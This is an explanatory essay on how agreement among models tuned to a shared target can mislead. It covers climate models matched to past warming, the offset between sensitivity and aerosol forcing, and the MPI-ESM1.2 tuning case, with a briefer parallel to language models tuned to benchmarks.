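# Agreement among models tuned to the same target: climate models matched to past warming and language models matched to shared benchmarks

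## What does it mean to tune many models to one target?

When separate groups model the same thing and get the same answer, people usually take the agreement as a reason to believe the answer. That reason is much weaker if each group knew the answer beforehand and adjusted its model to match it. The match then shows that the adjustment worked, but it might have worked just as well on a model with serious faults that offset one another.

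Climate science is in this position because research centres around the world simulate the same planet, whose past temperatures they all know. Artificial intelligence is too, because competing companies develop language models, the programs behind chatbots, and measure them on the same published tests. Tuning, in a sense that covers both fields, means adjusting or selecting a model, through its parameters, training data or design, based on how well it matches a known result. This result, called the tuning target, may be an observation, such as twentieth-century warming, or a test score.

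Most philosophers who have written about agreement among sources hold that it supports a conclusion only if the sources are sufficiently independent, as two witnesses are when they have not talked to each other. Dethier, in *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling*, thinks very little independence is enough. On either view, the strength of the support depends on how much more likely the agreement is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Suppose, for illustration, that a sound model matches the record four times in five and a faulty one matches it one time in five. A match then multiplies the odds that a model is sound by four. If tuning makes both kinds of model almost certain to match, a match barely changes those odds.

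The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Its *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) says that when modellers have tuned a model to an observation, the model's agreement with that observation gives no grounds for confidence in it. But the report adds that a model tuned to certain key observations may predict better than a similar model tuned less closely.

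### Climate models and why they need tuning

A climate model is a computer program that calculates how air, sea, ice and land exchange heat, water and momentum. It divides the atmosphere and ocean into a three-dimensional grid and calculates how conditions in each box change over short time steps. Much of the calculation rests on well-established physics, such as the equations of fluid motion and the conservation of energy. But global models typically have a grid spacing of 25 to 300 kilometres, according to *The Art and Science of Climate Model Tuning* (Hourdin, Mauritsen and colleagues, 2017), which is far larger than a cumulus cloud. For clouds, turbulence and other processes too small for the grid, modellers write a parameterization, an approximate rule that estimates the combined effect of a process from quantities the model calculates on the grid. One such rule estimates how much of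 a box is covered by cloud from the box's humidity and temperature.

These rules contain adjustable numbers, called parameters. Nobody knows the right value for many of them, and some do not correspond to anything an instrument could measure. A common example of a parameter is the speed at which ice crystals fall through a cloud. If a modeller raises it, the model has less ice cloud, so the planet absorbs more sunlight and more infrared radiation escapes to space. By trying different values, the modeller can bring both the absorbed sunlight and the escaping infrared close to the observed 240 watts per square metre.

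An error of a few per cent in a climate model's clouds can shift its temperature by as much as the warming the model is meant to explain. On balance, clouds cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre, and measurements leave that figure uncertain by several watts. Hourdin and colleagues point out that a change of 1 watt per square metre in a model's global energy balance, a twentieth of the cloud effect, typically moves its average surface temperature by 0.5 to 1.5 kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). They put the observed warming since the beginning of the industrial era at about 1 kelvin. Mauritsen and Roeckner (2020) observe in *Tuning the MPI-ESM1.2 Global Climate Model to Improve the Match* that without tuning, models would drift away from the Earth's actual climate.

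Modellers need to retune a model after any change to its physics, even if the new part is better than the one it replaces, because the change upsets the old balance. *From stable online coupling to decade-long climate simulations* (2026), on a machine-learning scheme for cloud processes, states this as a general rule.

The targets vary from centre to centre. The IPCC's *Framing, Context and Methods* groups them into three types: the average climate, regional features such as an ocean current, and historical trends. The most important global target is the energy balance at the top of the atmosphere. Scientists have adjusted the satellite record of the energy flows to fit what they know about the planet's near-balance, so even this target is partly constructed. The historical trend in global temperature is a more delicate choice, because people also use it to judge the models. Most of these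 models take part in the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which collects simulations from the world's climate models in numbered phases. The first phase drew on 11 modelling centres or consortia and the sixth, CMIP6, on 28.

### What sets the warming in a climate model

How far a model warms over the industrial era depends mainly on the forcing, the climate sensitivity and the ocean.

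The IPCC's *Glossary* (2021) defines radiative forcing as the change in the net flow of radiation, downward minus upward, caused by a change in an outside driver such as greenhouse gases, airborne particles or the sun. It is measured in watts per square metre. When the forcing is positive, more energy arrives than leaves, and the planet warms until it radiates as much energy as it receives.

Aerosols are fine particles suspended in the air, such as sulphate from burning coal. They scatter sunlight. They also seed cloud droplets, so a polluted cloud can have more droplets and reflect more light. Aerosol forcing is the total of these direct and cloud effects, and it is mostly a cooling. Scientists know the forcing from greenhouse gases fairly well but aerosol forcing much less well, so they are unsure how much of the greenhouse warming aerosols offset.

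Equilibrium climate sensitivity, or ECS, is the global warming, in kelvin, that a doubling of carbon dioxide causes once the climate has settled into a new steady state, which takes far longer than a century. In a global climate model, ECS results from feedbacks rather than from a value the modeller enters. Feedbacks are changes that warming causes and that in turn strengthen or weaken it. For example, snow melts and uncovers darker ground, or low clouds thin and let in more sun. Because some of the strongest feedbacks involve clouds, a model's ECS depends on some of the same uncertain parameters that modellers use to balance its energy budget.

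Ocean heat uptake is the flow of heat into the sea, which delays warming at the surface. The IPCC's *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* reports that the ocean has taken up 91% of the energy that the Earth system has gained. If two models have the same sensitivity and forcing, the one whose ocean takes up heat faster will show less surface warming in any given year, though both end up equally warm.

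Different combinations of sensitivity and forcing can therefore produce the same past warming. A model may combine a low sensitivity with a strong net forcing, or a high sensitivity with heavy aerosol cooling. Compensation occurs when two differences between models offset each other on the target, so that the models match it for different reasons. In 2007 the climate scientist Jeffrey Kiehl reported a pattern of this kind among climate models.

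### Language models and benchmark scores

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with often many billions of adjustable values. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Developers set the values by training. In the stage called pretraining, they run the network over an enormous body of text, compare its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjust all the values slightly to make that token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text fluently and has absorbed many facts from what people have written, along with some of their mistakes.

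Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers, so that the model learns to answer a question when it might otherwise have continued with another question. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a second model that imitates people's preferences, or a mechanical check, such as a program that runs code to see whether it works. Despite its name, fine-tuning is a stage of training, and it counts as tuning to a target, in the sense defined above, only when developers choose its examples or settings in light of a known test result.

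Language models are usually tested on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that answers 850 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly scores 85 per cent. This score is an average, like the global mean temperature, so it doesn't show which questions the model missed. Two models that score 85 per cent may have missed the same 150 questions or 150 entirely different ones.

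Language model developers watch benchmark scores while they work, which makes the scores tuning targets. They may raise a score by training on the test task, which means training on material that resembles the benchmark's tasks but doesn't necessarily include its items. Contamination is a cruder case, where the training data includes the test items themselves or close copies.

A language model can reproduce a memorised answer, whereas an ordinary climate model contains no copy of the temperature record and has to generate its curve from its physics and inputs. Benchmark developers can also write new questions whenever they like, but climate scientists have only one twentieth century to compare their models with.

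### How a model comes to match its target

In explicit tuning, someone changes a model to improve its match to a target. Climate modellers still do much of this by hand, running the model, comparing its output with observations, changing a parameter and running it again. Hand tuning relies on expert judgement and tries only a few combinations of parameters. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) contrasts this weakness with the wider search of automated methods. A typical automated method runs the model at a limited number of settings, fits a fast statistical approximation to the results, and uses that approximation to discard settings that are inconsistent with the observations.

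Automated tuning still requires judgement. Raising a parameter may improve a model's regional figures for the effect of clouds on infrared radiation but worsen those for the infrared radiation that escapes to space. According to *A Self-Diagnosing Structural Error-Aware Parameter Estimation Method for Earth System Models* (2026), no algorithm can decide which figures matter more, because that depends on what the scientists want the model for.

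Developers can match a model to a target by selection, without adjusting any parameters. According to Hourdin and colleagues, climate modellers may include or leave out a process, such as the effect of aerosols on clouds, depending on whether it helps the model match the historical warming. They may also replace a parameterization because they suspect it makes the model's climate sensitivity too low. A modelling centre with two estimates of past aerosol emissions could choose between them in the same way. Developers of language models routinely train versions on different mixtures of text, compare their scores and continue with the best one. Each of these choices may be sensible, but after enough of them, the remaining model is close to the target partly because its developers dropped versions that were further from it.

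Knowing the observed warming can also influence modellers who don't intend to tune to it. Suppose a new simulation warms twice as much as observed. The modeller will search the code for a mistake, and may well find one. If a mistake of the same size had brought the simulation closer to the record, the modeller would have had little reason to look. Some groups report that they do not tune to past warming, but Hourdin and colleagues doubt that even the developers can be sure of this, since a model has a long history and many people have worked on it. In *Tuning the climate sensitivity of a global model*, Mauritsen and Roeckner (2015) call some matching to the observed warming "practically unavoidable".

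Hourdin and colleagues use "tuning" mostly for choosing parameter values once the rest of the model is settled, while Mauritsen and Roeckner would apply it to any change guided by the model's results. The broader usage is better for judging agreement, because any such change makes a match weaker evidence. One test is whether the models would have turned out differently with a different target. If an unnoticed clerical error had halved the warming in the thermometer record, and the models would then have shown half the warming too, their match with the true record owes a great deal to tuning.

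### Two ways in which agreement can mislead

We already know how much the Earth has warmed and what the answers to a benchmark are. We are interested in off-target quantities, meaning anything the models predict or do that their developers did not use in tuning them. Agreement on the target can give a false impression of off-target quantities in two ways.

Off-target disagreement occurs when models that agree on the target diverge on other quantities. Suppose two climate models both show 1 kelvin of warming for the past century, but for the next century, under the same emissions, one shows 2 kelvin and the other 4.

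Compensation often has this result, because differences that cancel on the target need not cancel elsewhere. People may mistake the closeness of the models for a measure of how much scientists know. Hourdin and colleagues warn that if the modelling centres agreed on one combination of measures to tune to, the spread among their simulations would shrink artificially, which "would not reduce the uncertainty but only hide it."

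The other is shared error, where several models agree because they make the same mistake. Suppose two language models both score 85 per cent on a history test. A user asks them for the date of a treaty that the test does not cover, and both answer 1848 when the right year is 1846.

Tuning models to a common target can produce shared errors if the target rewards the same mistake in every model. Shared errors can also come from common ingredients, such as the same approximation in several climate models or the same web pages in the training data of several language models. Tuning does not always remove shared errors. For example, many climate models produce persistent bands of heavy tropical rain on both sides of the equator in the Pacific, a well-known fault that often remains after tuning.

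Off-target disagreement and shared error call for different checks. Comparing the models with one another on a new question will reveal disagreement, but it cannot reveal a shared error, because the models look just as they would if they were all right. Dethier describes a choice between two explanations of the agreement, that the models are tracking the truth or that they have a mistake in common. Deciding between them usually requires something from outside the set of models, such as an answer key or a measurement, and there is no measurement yet for the climate of 2100.

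## How can climate models with different sensitivities show the same past warming?

By the early 2000s, modelling centres had published simulations of twentieth-century warming that came close to the thermometer record and to one another, although their models' sensitivities differed widely. If the models had all had the same forcing and ocean heat uptake, the more sensitive ones would have shown more warming.

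Schwartz (2004), in *Uncertainty Requirements in Radiative Forcing of Climate Change*, pointed out that several models simulated similar past warming despite having different sensitivities. Each model reproduced the observed warming between 1900 and 1990, 0.48 ± 0.17 K, fairly well. The models agreed much less on two causes of that warming, with sensitivities differing by a factor of up to 1.7 and aerosol forcings by a factor of up to 1.8. Sensitivity could also vary widely within a single model. The UK Meteorological Office's model had a sensitivity of either 1.9 K or 5.4 K, depending on one change to its parameterization of clouds.

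### Kiehl's comparison

In *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity*, Kiehl (2007) looked for the explanation in the forcing. He collected results published from 1995 to 2004 for nine coupled models, which simulate the atmosphere and ocean together, and two energy balance models, which reduce the planet to a few equations for its heat budget. For each model, he compared the equilibrium climate sensitivity (ECS) with the total anthropogenic forcing, the sum of all the human influences in the simulation.

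Total forcing differed between models by slightly more than a factor of two, about as much as sensitivity did, and models with a higher sensitivity had a smaller forcing. Most of the difference in forcing came from aerosols, whose forcing varied threefold. *Kiehl (2007) on Tuning GCMs* (2007), a post on the sceptical blog Climate Audit, reprints Kiehl's explanation of why the forcings could differ so much. The history of the main greenhouse gases is well established, but there was no standard dataset for aerosols, ozone or natural influences, so modelling centres could use different ones.

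Kiehl concluded that the forcing "compensates for the model sensitivity", and that this largely explains how such different models can all simulate the observed warming. He also drew the curve the models would lie on if the compensation were exact. The models were scattered around it, which he attributed mostly to differences in how much heat their oceans stored.

Kiehl's sample of eleven models was small and mixed. He found it hard to imagine that the result did not apply to the latest models, but he had not tested them. His comparison also doesn't show whether tuning caused the pattern. Many models calculate aerosol forcing from their own simulated particles and clouds, so modelers don't set it directly.

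### The arithmetic of compensation

A short calculation shows why the forcing has to fall as the sensitivity rises. Nearly all the energy that a forcing *F* adds either escapes to space as the planet warms or goes into the ocean. Let *T* be the warming so far and λ (lambda) the extra energy that escapes for each kelvin of warming, so that λ*T* escapes in all. While the forcing is rising steadily, the flow of heat into the ocean also grows roughly in proportion to the warming, so it can be written as κ*T*, where κ (kappa) is the ocean's uptake per kelvin. The energy budget is then *F* = λ*T* + κ*T*, which gives

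*T* = *F* / (λ + κ).

λ determines a model's sensitivity. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. Once the climate has settled, the ocean takes up no more heat, the warming equals the ECS, and the full 3.7 watts per square metre escape to space, so λ = 3.7/ECS. A more sensitive model has a smaller λ, which means it radiates less extra energy per kelvin of warming and must warm more before its energy budget balances again.

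The formula is crude and fails for sudden events such as volcanic eruptions, but it works well for a slow build-up of greenhouse gases. *Transient climate response estimated from radiative forcing and observed temperature change* (Gregory and Forster, 2008) used the same proportionality between forcing and warming to project twenty-first-century warming, and its results agreed with the range from full climate models.

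Two imaginary models both show 0.7 K of past warming, and both have a κ of 0.7 watts per square metre per kelvin. The first has an ECS of 2 K, so its λ is 3.7/2 = 1.85 and it needs a forcing of 0.7 × (1.85 + 0.7), or about 1.79 watts per square metre. The second has an ECS of 4.5 K, so its λ is only 0.82 and it needs a forcing of about 1.07 watts per square metre.

The two models can have the same greenhouse gases and still differ in total forcing. *Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?* (Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues, 2010) puts the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases at about 2.6 watts per square metre in 2005. If aerosols are the only other forcing, theirs must be about −0.8 in the less sensitive model and −1.5 in the more sensitive one. The two aerosol figures are illustrative and do not describe any real pair of models.

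Suppose the two models now swap aerosol forcings. The more sensitive model, which now has the weaker aerosol cooling, warms by about 1.2 K, and the other warms by about 0.4 K. Their warming, which was identical before the swap, now differs by a factor of nearly three.

Because both models lose the same amount of heat to the ocean, their forcings need to differ only by a factor of about 1.7, even though one sensitivity is 2.25 times the other. Kiehl's calculation treats the ocean slightly differently. Knutti (2008), in *Why are climate models reproducing the observed global surface warming so well?*, describes it as using a fixed heat uptake of 0.7 watts per square metre, with an uncertainty of 0.2, regardless of the model's warming. On that assumption, the two imaginary models need forcings of about 2.0 and 1.3 watts per square metre, and the more sensitive model still needs the smaller forcing.

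Solving the same formula for sensitivity shows that the observed warming constrains it only weakly when the forcing is uncertain. In 2007 the IPCC estimated the total human forcing since 1750 at 1.6 watts per square metre, with a 90 per cent range of 0.6 to 2.4. With 0.7 K of warming and the same κ, a forcing of 2.4 implies an ECS of about 1.4 K, and a forcing of 0.6 implies more than 20 K. The observed warming alone would not exclude 20 K, although other evidence makes it extremely implausible.

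### Why aerosols leave so much room

Small changes in the air can produce large aerosol forcings. Schwartz's 2004 paper gives two examples. If human activity thickened the haze over the cloud-free parts of the planet by an amount close to the detection limit of well-calibrated instruments, the forcing would be about −1 watt per square metre. A 30 per cent increase in the number of droplets in low clouds over the sea would have about the same effect. Either effect is larger than the difference in forcing between the two imaginary models.

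The IPCC's 2007 range for aerosol forcing, which Schwartz and colleagues adopted in their 2010 paper, ran from −0.6 to −2.4 watts per square metre. Both −0.8 and −1.5 lie inside it. The illustration leaves out ozone near the surface, which has a warming effect of about 0.35 watts per square metre. With ozone included, the two models would need aerosol forcings of about −1.2 and −1.9, which are still within the range. The aerosol measurements available at the time therefore could not have ruled out either model.

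The 2010 paper also shows how much warming aerosols may have offset. If ECS is 3 K, the IPCC's best estimate, the long-lived greenhouse gases in the air by 2005 would eventually warm the planet by 2.1 K, but the observed warming was about 0.8 K. Heat going into the ocean accounted for less than a quarter of the gap, and natural cooling could have accounted for about 15 per cent. The rest had to come from aerosol cooling, a sensitivity below 3 K, or both, and Schwartz and colleagues could not determine the proportions.

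### Circular reasoning and false certainty

Researchers can estimate aerosol forcing from the observed warming. In a letter to *Science*, *The Parasol Effect on Climate*, Crutzen and Ramanathan (2003) started with 2.7 watts per square metre (W/m²) of forcing from greenhouse gases and ozone. They multiplied the observed warming, 0.6 K, by 2 W/m² per kelvin to get the extra energy escaping to space, 1.2 W/m². The ocean was taking up another 0.3 W/m². That left 1.2 W/m² unaccounted for, and they inferred that aerosols and clouds had reflected that much sunlight.

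Their value of λ, 2 watts per kelvin, corresponds to an ECS of about 1.9 K. If they had used 1 watt per kelvin, for an ECS of 3.7 K, the same subtraction would have left 1.8 watts for aerosols and clouds. A model with either sensitivity would reproduce the 0.6 K if given the matching aerosol forcing. But that forcing was calculated from the 0.6 K, so reproducing the warming does not test the model.

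Theodore Anderson, Robert Charlson, Schwartz and four colleagues made this objection in a reply to the letter. They argued that scientists cannot use the temperature record to judge climate models or infer the sensitivity unless they can establish aerosol forcing without that record. The alternative is to calculate the forcing "forward", from emissions, the properties of the particles and their effects on clouds. At the time, forward calculations allowed much stronger aerosol cooling than any estimate inferred from the warming, and they insisted that only better knowledge of aerosols could resolve the difference.

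Modellers risk "circular logic" if they derive a model's forcing from the temperature record and then count the model's match with that record as evidence for the model. Schwartz, Charlson and colleagues (2012), in *Reply to "Comments on 'Why Hasn't Earth Warmed as Much as Expected?'"*, trace this warning to a 2000 paper by Rodhe, Charlson and Anderson.

The IPCC's 2007 report showed the twentieth-century warming from 58 simulations by 14 models as a fairly narrow band around the observations. In *Quantifying climate change*, Schwartz, Charlson and Rodhe (2007) compared that band with the IPCC's own uncertainty about the forcing. The forcing was uncertain by a factor of four, from 0.6 to 2.4 watts per square metre, but the simulated warming varied only by a factor of about two, from 0.5 to 1.0 K. They would have expected the warming to vary more than the forcing, because the band should include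 both the uncertainty in the forcing and the differences between the models.

They suggested that the forcings in the simulations might not have covered the full range of uncertainty, or that the more sensitive models might have had the smaller forcings. Kiehl's results, published a few months later, support both explanations for the older models he studied. The forcings in those models varied by a factor of about two and were smaller in the more sensitive models. Omissions also narrowed the choice of forcing in the newer models. According to Knutti, only 7 of 23 included the effect of aerosols on the brightness of clouds.

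In either case, Schwartz and colleagues wrote, the narrow band gave "a false sense of the certainty that has been achieved". They proposed that modellers run each model over the whole range of plausible forcings, which would show the real uncertainty in the simulated warming. Modellers could also give every model the same forcing, so that models with different sensitivities would show different amounts of warming.

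According to RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, several of the IPCC report's lead authors replied that the critique had ignored or misread key findings of the report. Knutti accepted that the compensation existed but denied that it was a problem, because he regards the observed warming as a constraint on the models. Huybers (2010) adds a technical reservation about comparing the ranges, since warming need not be strictly proportional to forcing when the climate takes a long time to adjust, but he still thinks the mismatch points to compensation. The charge of false certainty is nevertheless fair, because the band shows only how far apart the simulations were, given the forcings each centre used.

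### How strong was the compensation in CMIP3?

The models in the 2007 report belonged to CMIP3, a newer generation than most of those Kiehl had studied. Knutti found that the more sensitive models tended to have lower total forcing, with a correlation of about −0.5, where −1 would be an exact inverse relationship and 0 would be no relationship. He found no correlation between sensitivity and the efficiency of ocean heat uptake, so the more sensitive models did not generally have oceans that slowed the warming by taking up heat more efficiently.

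To test the effect of a correlation of −0.5, Knutti ran a simpler climate model many times with different sensitivities and aerosol forcings. He selected one set of runs in which sensitivity and forcing were unrelated and another in which their correlation was −0.5. The spread of simulated temperatures was about 20 per cent smaller in the second set. With a correlation of −0.8, the spread over the twentieth century shrank by more than half. By this measure, compensation made the CMIP3 models agree somewhat better than they otherwise would have, but the effects were far from cancelling exactly, as they did in the two imaginary models.

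Crook and Forster (2011), in *A balance between radiative forcing and climate feedback*, analysed the eleven CMIP3 models whose twentieth-century runs included both human and natural forcings, and divided each model's warming into three parts. Most modelling centres had not published their forcings, so Crook and Forster inferred them with a method close to one that Forster and Taylor (2006) had proposed.

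They began with a standard experiment in which carbon dioxide rises by 1 per cent a year until it doubles, after about 70 years. The forcing in that experiment is well known, so they could measure how much each model's radiation changes per kelvin of warming. They then used that response, along with the model's warming and its imbalance between incoming and outgoing energy in the twentieth-century run, to calculate the forcing in that run. The method assumes that a model's feedbacks are equally strong in both runs, so any difference in their strength causes an error in the inferred forcing.

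Finally, they converted each part into kelvins. The forcing part is the warming that would occur if the planet's only response to warming were to radiate more heat. The feedback part is what changes in water vapour, clouds, snow and ice add to that. The last part, storage and transport of heat, is negative in the global average because the ocean takes up heat. The table gives the trends over the century for five of the models, along with each model's transient climate response, which is its warming when carbon dioxide has doubled in the standard experiment.

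| Model | Transient climate response (K) | Forcing (K) | Feedbacks (K) | Heat storage and transport (K) | Total warming, 1900–1999 (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCAR PCM1 | 1.27 | 0.39 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.59 |
| NCAR CCSM3.0 | 1.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | −0.17 | 0.87 |
| MIUB ECHO-G | 1.90 | 0.31 | 0.37 | −0.07 | 0.61 |
| MIROC3.2(medres) | 2.01 | 0.28 | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.43 |
| MIROC3.2(hires) | 2.64 | 0.38 | 0.56 | −0.22 | 0.73 |

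The observed trend was 0.67 K. MIROC3.2(medres), a Japanese model, has the second-highest transient response of the eleven, so it should have warmed more than most, but it warmed least. Its forcing contributed only 0.28 K, among the smallest amounts in the group, and heat storage reduced its warming by 0.18 K. The model has strong feedbacks, but feedbacks amplify existing warming, so the weak forcing limited their contribution too. The American model CCSM3.0 has a below-average transient response but warmed most because it had the largest forcing. Crook and Forster attribute these reversals to differences in which influences the modelling centres included, such as soot, dust, changes in land use and the effect of sulphate on clouds.

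MIROC3.2(medres) was the only one of the eleven models in which the offsetting differences left too little warming to reconcile with the observed trend, even after Crook and Forster allowed for natural variability. PCM1 and ECHO-G better illustrate agreement for different reasons. They warmed by almost the same amount, 0.59 and 0.61 K, and their feedbacks contributed nearly equally. Forcing contributed 0.08 K more warming in PCM1 than in ECHO-G, but ocean heat storage offset this by reducing PCM1's warming by 0.08 K more.

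Across the whole group, models with a larger transient response had only a weak tendency to have less warming from forcing. Crook and Forster report a correlation of −0.30 after leaving out MIROC3.2(hires), whose strong forcing contribution they link to its unusually large heat storage. With that model included, their published figures give a correlation close to zero, so the relation depends on one model out of eleven and isn't firm. Their inferred forcing also includes volcanoes, the sun and rapid adjustments of the atmosphere, so it isn't quite the quantity that Kiehl compared. The case-by-case evidence is stronger. Forcing and feedbacks contributed about equally to the differences between the models, and a model's transient response was a poor guide to how much it had warmed in the twentieth century.

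A model could also match the global warming because its regional errors cancelled out. The American model GFDL CM2.1 warmed by 0.56 K, which is compatible with the observed trend, but it warmed the tropics too much and the Arctic too little. Few of the models reproduced the strong warming between 1918 and 1940, and only three warmed the tropics enough in that period. Crook and Forster tried to use such details of timing and latitude to identify which models had the right mixture of forcing and feedback, but the uncertainties were too large to tell the models apart.

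In the next generation, CMIP5, aerosol forcing still varied widely, from −0.35 to −1.60 watts per square metre across the 14 models in *Why does aerosol forcing control historical global-mean surface temperature change*. But in these models, warming varied with aerosol forcing. The correlation between the two exceeded 0.9 for trends that began between 1860 and 1950 and ended around 2000, so the models with the strongest aerosol cooling generally warmed least. The correlation would have been close to zero if higher sensitivity had fully offset the stronger cooling.

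## Did modellers tune to the warming record?

In many climate models, sensitivity and forcing partly offset each other, but a correlation between them does not show why. Modellers may have deliberately adjusted their models until the simulated warming matched observations, or selected the versions and forcing data that gave plausible results. The cause may instead be physical, if the cloud processes that make a model sensitive to carbon dioxide also strengthen the cooling from its aerosols. Unlike adjustment and selection, this physical link would produce the correlation without any use of the observed warming.

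### What the modelling centres report

In August and September 2014, Hourdin and colleagues polled 23 modelling centres, most of which discussed the questions among several people before sending one answer. All but one said they adjust parameters to get properties such as the energy balance right. Eight centres (35 per cent) rated twentieth-century warming as very important or decisive in developing their model, while seven (30 per cent) would not consider it at all. The centres were attending a meeting on tuning, so the poll may over-represent modellers who are comfortable with the practice.

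Only 21 per cent of the centres said they use simulations of the twentieth century when they adjust parameters, fewer than said the warming was important. The two answers are compatible because a centre can tune to the warming record without simulating the twentieth century until the model is finished. A full simulation of the century is slow, because the ocean has to settle first, but short runs of the atmosphere alone give an estimate of a model's forcing or its sensitivity. Modellers can guess from experience with earlier versions which values will produce about the right warming, and aim for those.

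*Practice and philosophy of climate model tuning across six US modeling centers* (Schmidt, Bader and colleagues, 2017) found that the six centres have much in common but differ significantly on some points, including whether they explicitly use the historical record. Schmidt announced the paper on Twitter, saying he was tired of explaining that climate models aren't tuned to twentieth-century temperature trends. The paper's summary doesn't support a claim that strong. According to Mauritsen and Roeckner, at least one American centre, the Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL), took the record into account when it tuned both the aerosol forcing and the sensitivity of a model.

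The journal editor who handled Schmidt's paper takes a middle position in *practice and philosophy of climate* (2017), a post on the blog julesandjames. The editor has seen groups simulate the twentieth century at an early stage, get a poor result and redesign part of the model, probably to fix something more specific than the trend. But the editor says modellers certainly do not repeat the simulation with different parameters until it matches the warming record. The post cites the climate scientist Isaac Held, who argues that the way modellers construct and evaluate their models builds in some of the warming. The editor leans towards Held's view, but suspects that the effect is small enough for "untuned" to be a fair description.

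Centres also differed in how they developed their models for CMIP6, the most recent phase covered here. *Assessment of large-scale indices of surface temperature during the historical period* (Bodas-Salcedo, Gregory and colleagues, 2023) gives several examples. The team behind the American model E3SM simulated the historical period with a nearly final version and changed nothing in response. The French centre IPSL did not use historical simulations in development, but it used a few observations from the historical period to choose which of about a dozen runs to list first. Choosing a run does not alter the model, but anyone who downloads only that run may see a closer match than the model usually gives.

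The Hadley Centre, the climate research arm of the UK Met Office, did not tune its CMIP6 models to the warming record, but its modellers made several changes to ensure that the total present-day forcing was positive. This requirement is much looser than matching the observed warming, but the two are related, since a model with negative forcing would cool. In 2020 the centre changed its policy. A workshop of the model's users agreed that its simulation of the historical record was one of its key errors, and the centre set up a group to improve it. Under the revised procedure, developers will run a small set of historical simulations late in the development cycle, while they can still change the model.

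Bodas-Salcedo and colleagues also tested whether each CMIP6 model's global warming was compatible with the observations, allowing for natural variability and measurement error, and half of the models failed. Far fewer should have failed if nearly all centres had tuned closely and successfully to the record.

Some centres have released a model despite a poor match to past warming. GFDL's earlier model CM3 warmed too little over the twentieth century because its aerosols cooled the planet strongly through their effect on clouds. After GFDL had frozen the model, tests showed that it would warm more realistically if cloud droplets turned to rain at a smaller size. Hourdin and colleagues point out that the size required was smaller than observations support. *Aerosol effects on cloud water amounts were successfully simulated* likewise reports that a model using the droplet size that best reproduces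 past temperatures cannot reproduce the vertical structure of clouds that satellites observe.

Such testimony is incomplete because CMIP5 did not require centres to document how they tuned their models. Hourdin and colleagues suggest that modellers saw tuning as an unavoidable but dirty part of the work, and that some may have feared giving arguments to people who reject climate projections. A modeller writing on RealClimate in 2016 disputed a similar account in *Science* that described tuning as a taboo. Few centres recorded their tuning decisions in enough detail for outsiders to trace how past warming influenced them.

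### How the Max Planck Institute lowered its model's sensitivity

The clearest account comes from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg, where Mauritsen and Roeckner helped develop the model MPI-ESM1.2. Its predecessor, used in CMIP5, had an ECS of 3.5 K and simulated more warming than was observed. After releasing that model, the team found programming errors that affected the conservation of energy and the calculation of cloud cover. They finished a corrected version of the atmosphere model in October 2013 and soon found that its ECS was about 7 K. Its low clouds over the tropical oceans dissipated rapidly as the climate warmed, which let in more sunlight and caused further warming.

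A model this sensitive would have overshot the observed warming by even more than its predecessor did. The team could have offset the excess with stronger aerosol cooling, but at the time they had no plans to add more aerosol effects and no aerosol scheme they could easily adjust. Restoring the programming errors was not an option. They decided to lower the sensitivity, aiming for 3 K, and discussed rejecting any version above 4 K. They would probably also have rejected a version below 2 K, because it would have warmed too little. They based the target on their experience as of 2014, not on a detailed calculation of the sensitivity needed to match the warming record.

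To tune the sensitivity, they needed a quick way to estimate it. In the usual method, modellers let the ocean and atmosphere settle over hundreds or thousands of simulated years, abruptly quadruple the carbon dioxide, and run the model for another 150 years. This takes weeks or months of real time. The team used an older shortcut and ran only the atmosphere, twice, for about ten simulated years. One run used observed sea surface temperatures, and the other used the same temperatures raised by 4 K everywhere. They then estimated λ, the extra energy that escapes to space per kelvin of warming, by dividing the difference between the runs' energy balances at the top of the atmosphere by the warming.

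This λ is not quite the value that a full simulation would give, partly because the sea ice cannot melt in these runs. The team therefore used only its change from the older model, whose ECS they already knew:

new ECS ≈ 3.5 K × (old λ / new λ).

The corrected model's λ was about half its old value, which gives an estimated sensitivity of 7 K. Both runs could finish overnight, so the team could change a cloud parameter one day and see its approximate effect on sensitivity the next.

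The most effective parameter controls how strongly air rising in shallow clouds mixes with the air around it. The corrected model had almost all of its low cloud in the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere. When the climate warmed, shallow convection carried more moisture out of this layer, and the clouds dried out. In an early test, the team increased the mixing tenfold, and the rising air shed more of its moisture between about one and three kilometres, so clouds formed there too. In a warmer climate, cloud at that height increased enough to roughly offset the loss below. The stronger mixing alone removed most of the excess sensitivity.

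After various other changes, the team tuned the coupled model and found that the estimated sensitivity had risen again to nearly 5 K. A full test with quadrupled carbon dioxide gave 4.8 K, which confirmed that the overnight method worked. The team traced the increase to particular parameters and built another version, but it had too little rain over tropical land and its sea ice was too thin. They had earlier fixed both faults with settings that turned out to raise the sensitivity.

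The aims conflicted because changes that lowered the model's sensitivity had side effects elsewhere. Some clouds contain both ice and droplets that stay liquid below 0 °C. As the climate warms, liquid replaces some of the ice, which dampens the warming because liquid clouds reflect more sunlight. A model with more ice in its present-day clouds has more ice to lose, so its sensitivity is lower. But icy clouds also let more summer sunlight through to the Arctic, which thins the sea ice. Similarly, lowering the humidity at which clouds begin to form at certain heights reduced the sensitivity but also dried the tropical land. The team reached an acceptable compromise only after they found another way to control sensitivity, through the low sheets of cloud that form beneath a layer of warmer air.

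The final model had an ECS of about 2.8 K. The average of 100 simulations with a closely related version, which has the same sensitivity, followed the observed long-term warming very well. A simplified calculation suggested that the choice of method also mattered, because a model with an ECS of 7 K and strong aerosol cooling would have been too cold in the late twentieth century.

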